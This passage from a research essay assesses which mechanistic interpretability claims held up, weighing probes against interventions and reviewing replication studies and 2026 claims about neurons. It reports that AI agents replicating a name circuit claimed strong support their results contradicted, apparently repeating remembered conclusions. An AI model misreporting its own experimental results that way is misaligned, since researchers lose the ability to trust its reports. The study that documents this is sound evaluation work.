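The level of a claim separates the outcomes much better than the type of evidence does. Six of the seven claims about presence or use held, but only two of the ten decided claims about places, directions and algorithms did. In each of the four papers with two rows, the lower claim held and the higher one was narrowed or overturned, although the same team made both, usually from the same experiments. Some of this is hindsight, since it is easy to divide a paper's claims where later work divided them. But when an intervention succeeded, the claim it tests most directly,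 that the model uses the information, does seem to have been likely to hold. Claims that the information sits in only one place were much less likely to hold.

### How far two verdicts move the figures

Several verdicts could reasonably have been different. Azaria and Mitchell's claim about the model's internal state would count as held if it means only that truth is decodable, and if one attributes the failure to their classifier. The induction-head claim would count as narrowed if it is about language models in general. The claim about places would count as narrowed if it means that the model built the map itself. The name-circuit claim would count as held if one gives full weight to the paper's acknowledgement that parts of the mechanism were missing.

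| Verdicts | Probe-only claims that held | Intervention-backed claims that held |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 33% | 55% |
| Internal state held, induction heads narrowed | 50% | 45% |
| Places narrowed, name circuit held | 17% | 64% |

Two changes can therefore reverse the lead or more than double it. Reclassifying a single row also changes the figures. They become 40% and 50% if the claim about Othello-GPT's format counts as intervention-backed because its paper contained an intervention.

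### Other explanations for the gap

Even a larger gap would not prove that interventions predict better, partly because the evidence is circular. Later researchers confirmed all four claims of use by intervening again, often in the same way. A steering direction that works through a pathway the model does not normally use will probably work in another laboratory too. For each of the six decided probe-only claims, by contrast, the most telling test was another probe. Among the tests in the table, only those on addition and permutations relied heavily on reading a network's weights, which comes closest to an independent check.

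Leaving failed interventions unpublished can also widen the gap between probes and interventions. Suppose 100 claims have passed a probe and 50 of them are true. Researchers then try interventions, which succeed on 40 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. If they publish these 50 with the intervention and the other 50 with the probe alone, 80% of the intervention-backed claims will be true, but only 20% of the probe-only claims will be. The interventions are informative, but the comparison makes probes look worse than they are, because half of all the claims that passed a probe were true. Nobody knows how often failed interventions go unpublished in this way.

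Age explains little here. Older claims have had more time to fail, but the median year is 2022 for both groups.

Differences between research teams are harder to rule out. A team that runs an intervention may also choose better controls or word its claims more cautiously. Marks and Tegmark's claim, for example, might have lasted without the intervention, because they had trained on negated statements from the start.

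Famous claims are tested more often, which probably lowers the survival rate of both groups. Other teams have rescored the name circuit, found it again by another method and tried it on new sentences, and each test could have exposed a limit. A little-known circuit with the same flaws would not have been tested this way and would still be undecided. The table is therefore weak evidence of how a typical interpretability claim would do under the same scrutiny. If claims with interventions attract more scrutiny, the table also understates their advantage.

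### Systematic checks

A better count would start from a list of papers chosen before anyone knew whether their claims would last. The few systematic checks so far have mostly examined whether experiments run and whether reports match their results.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reads a research report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they extend to new models or data. They applied it to 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten replicating published work and ten answering open-ended questions. People produced the other ten.

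Over 90% of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence, such as a conclusion without a test of statistical significance. These figures sound worse than they are because a single failed checklist item was enough, and the reproducibility items included needlessly repeated code. The agent also evaluated each project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any evaluation. The sample included only ten human-written projects, so the figures are not an error rate for published research.

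In one serious failure, an AI agent trying to replicate the name circuit reported strong support, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, an agent proposed a circuit whose removal did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. Bai and colleagues suspect that some agents reported conclusions they remembered from their training data instead of the ones their experiments supported.

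Three of the study's researchers evaluated the same projects by hand, one person per project, and found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. Its judgements agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it could not run the code. Reading a paper without running its code, as most reviewers do, is evidently a poor way to find such problems.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could design experiments to check published claims. They chose 16 recent papers on nine topics in interpretability and gave three systems only the claim from each, without the paper or its code. Three human experts and two language models graded the attempts. The human experts gave the team's own system, also called Mechanist, scores between 83.3% and 92.2% for design, execution, analysis and use of data.

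These percentages rate how well the system carried out its experiments, not how many claims it confirmed. An attempt that reached a different result could still score well if it explained the difference plausibly. The experiment also shows how a sound claim might fail to replicate. For one claim about steering, Mechanist used the specialised method that the experiment required and chose the steering strength on separate data. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, used a simpler method and a fixed strength. A null result from Claude Code might have reflected only those choices.

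A result can be reproduced perfectly without testing its interpretation. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT still fail when retrained, yet the conclusion that the board had no simple linear code was wrong. Hase and colleagues reproduced the success of ROME's edits and used it to show that the edits were poor evidence of where a fact was stored. Stander and colleagues repeated the permutation experiment and inferred a different algorithm. Confirming an interpretation often requires a different experiment that can distinguish it from rival interpretations.

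The code for the probing analysis was missing from one of the human-written projects that Bai and colleagues examined. This makes the published result harder to check, but it is not evidence that the result is false.

Lan and colleagues argue that this kind of checking should continue after publication. They propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, from which researchers would develop guidelines for each method. Their initial advice is to follow a probe with an intervention, to repeat patching with several kinds of prompt, and to test steering on varied benchmarks. They also want a record of which claims depend on which others. When doubts arose about tracing, anyone could have used such a record to look up the editing methods that relied on it. The proposal is still untested, and they warn against treating a checklist as proof of quality.

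One public scorecard, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of Othello-GPT, grades the evidence on criteria from several sciences and calls it "causally suggestive". But it describes the original finding as a linear representation, when the original paper reported a nonlinear one. It therefore misses the one part of the claim that later work overturned, so it is not a reliable source of verdicts for this count.

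### Two open claims from 2026

Claims whose fate is still unknown offer a fairer test, because nobody can adjust the prediction to fit the outcome. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed that language models have an internal workspace, the "J-space". A workspace is where one part of a system leaves information for other parts to use, so showing that concepts can be read there is not enough. Researchers would overturn the claim if they could replace a concept in the J-space without changing any later step of the model's reasoning. They would narrow it if the replacement did change those steps but the model could reason equally well with the whole space ablated, because the J-space would then be one route among several. Judging by the record so far, a claim that models use the information there is more likely to last than a claim that their reasoning depends on that one space.

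The other claim concerns single neurons. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on 15 October 2026, that this was mostly a misreading. A famous neuron in an early vision model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, since it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces.

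Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat the positive and negative sides of each neuron as two separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL. The results differ partly because the model and the measure changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when he returned to GPT-2 XL with newer tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

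The audit figures are observational, because they depend on judging what a neuron's activity has in common across texts. They also depend on what counts as one job for a neuron. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as a single concept that grew offshoots, but a stricter judge could count at least two. He acknowledges that the percentages change with how strictly one counts, and he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, whose work on Othello-GPT and modular addition appears in the table, objected in IBTimes UK that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

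Part of the idea already had independent support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. But a description can use few neurons even if each has several meanings, so this doesn't establish that most neurons have only one meaning.

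Interventions followed the essay within weeks. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, studied the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

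These results are good evidence that strong activations matter most and that short descriptions capture much of what they do. They are weaker evidence for "one main concept", because it is fairly easy to tell the passages that activate a neuron most from random text, and a description could list two unrelated meanings and still do well. The companion paper also makes a more cautious claim than the essay, that neurons have a small number of functions, usually with one dominant, and it acknowledges that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

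In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure counts only concepts added at the same time. One neuron, for example, adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the same word each time, but someone who looked only at the texts that activate it might conclude that it mixes unrelated concepts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a behaviour can be hard to locate even when individual neurons are readable.

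Tigges and colleagues name three results that would have counted against neurons as units of study. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, so that only groups or directions made sense. Their strongest activations might come from inputs too varied for any short description. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires. Independent teams could look for all three in other models, using a definition of "one concept" fixed in advance and judges who don't know whether they are looking at a neuron or a random direction. If random directions passed as often as neurons, the 90% would reflect a lenient definition, which would overturn the claim. If neurons did clearly better but most had several unrelated functions under the stricter definition, that would narrow the claim to something close to the companion paper's.
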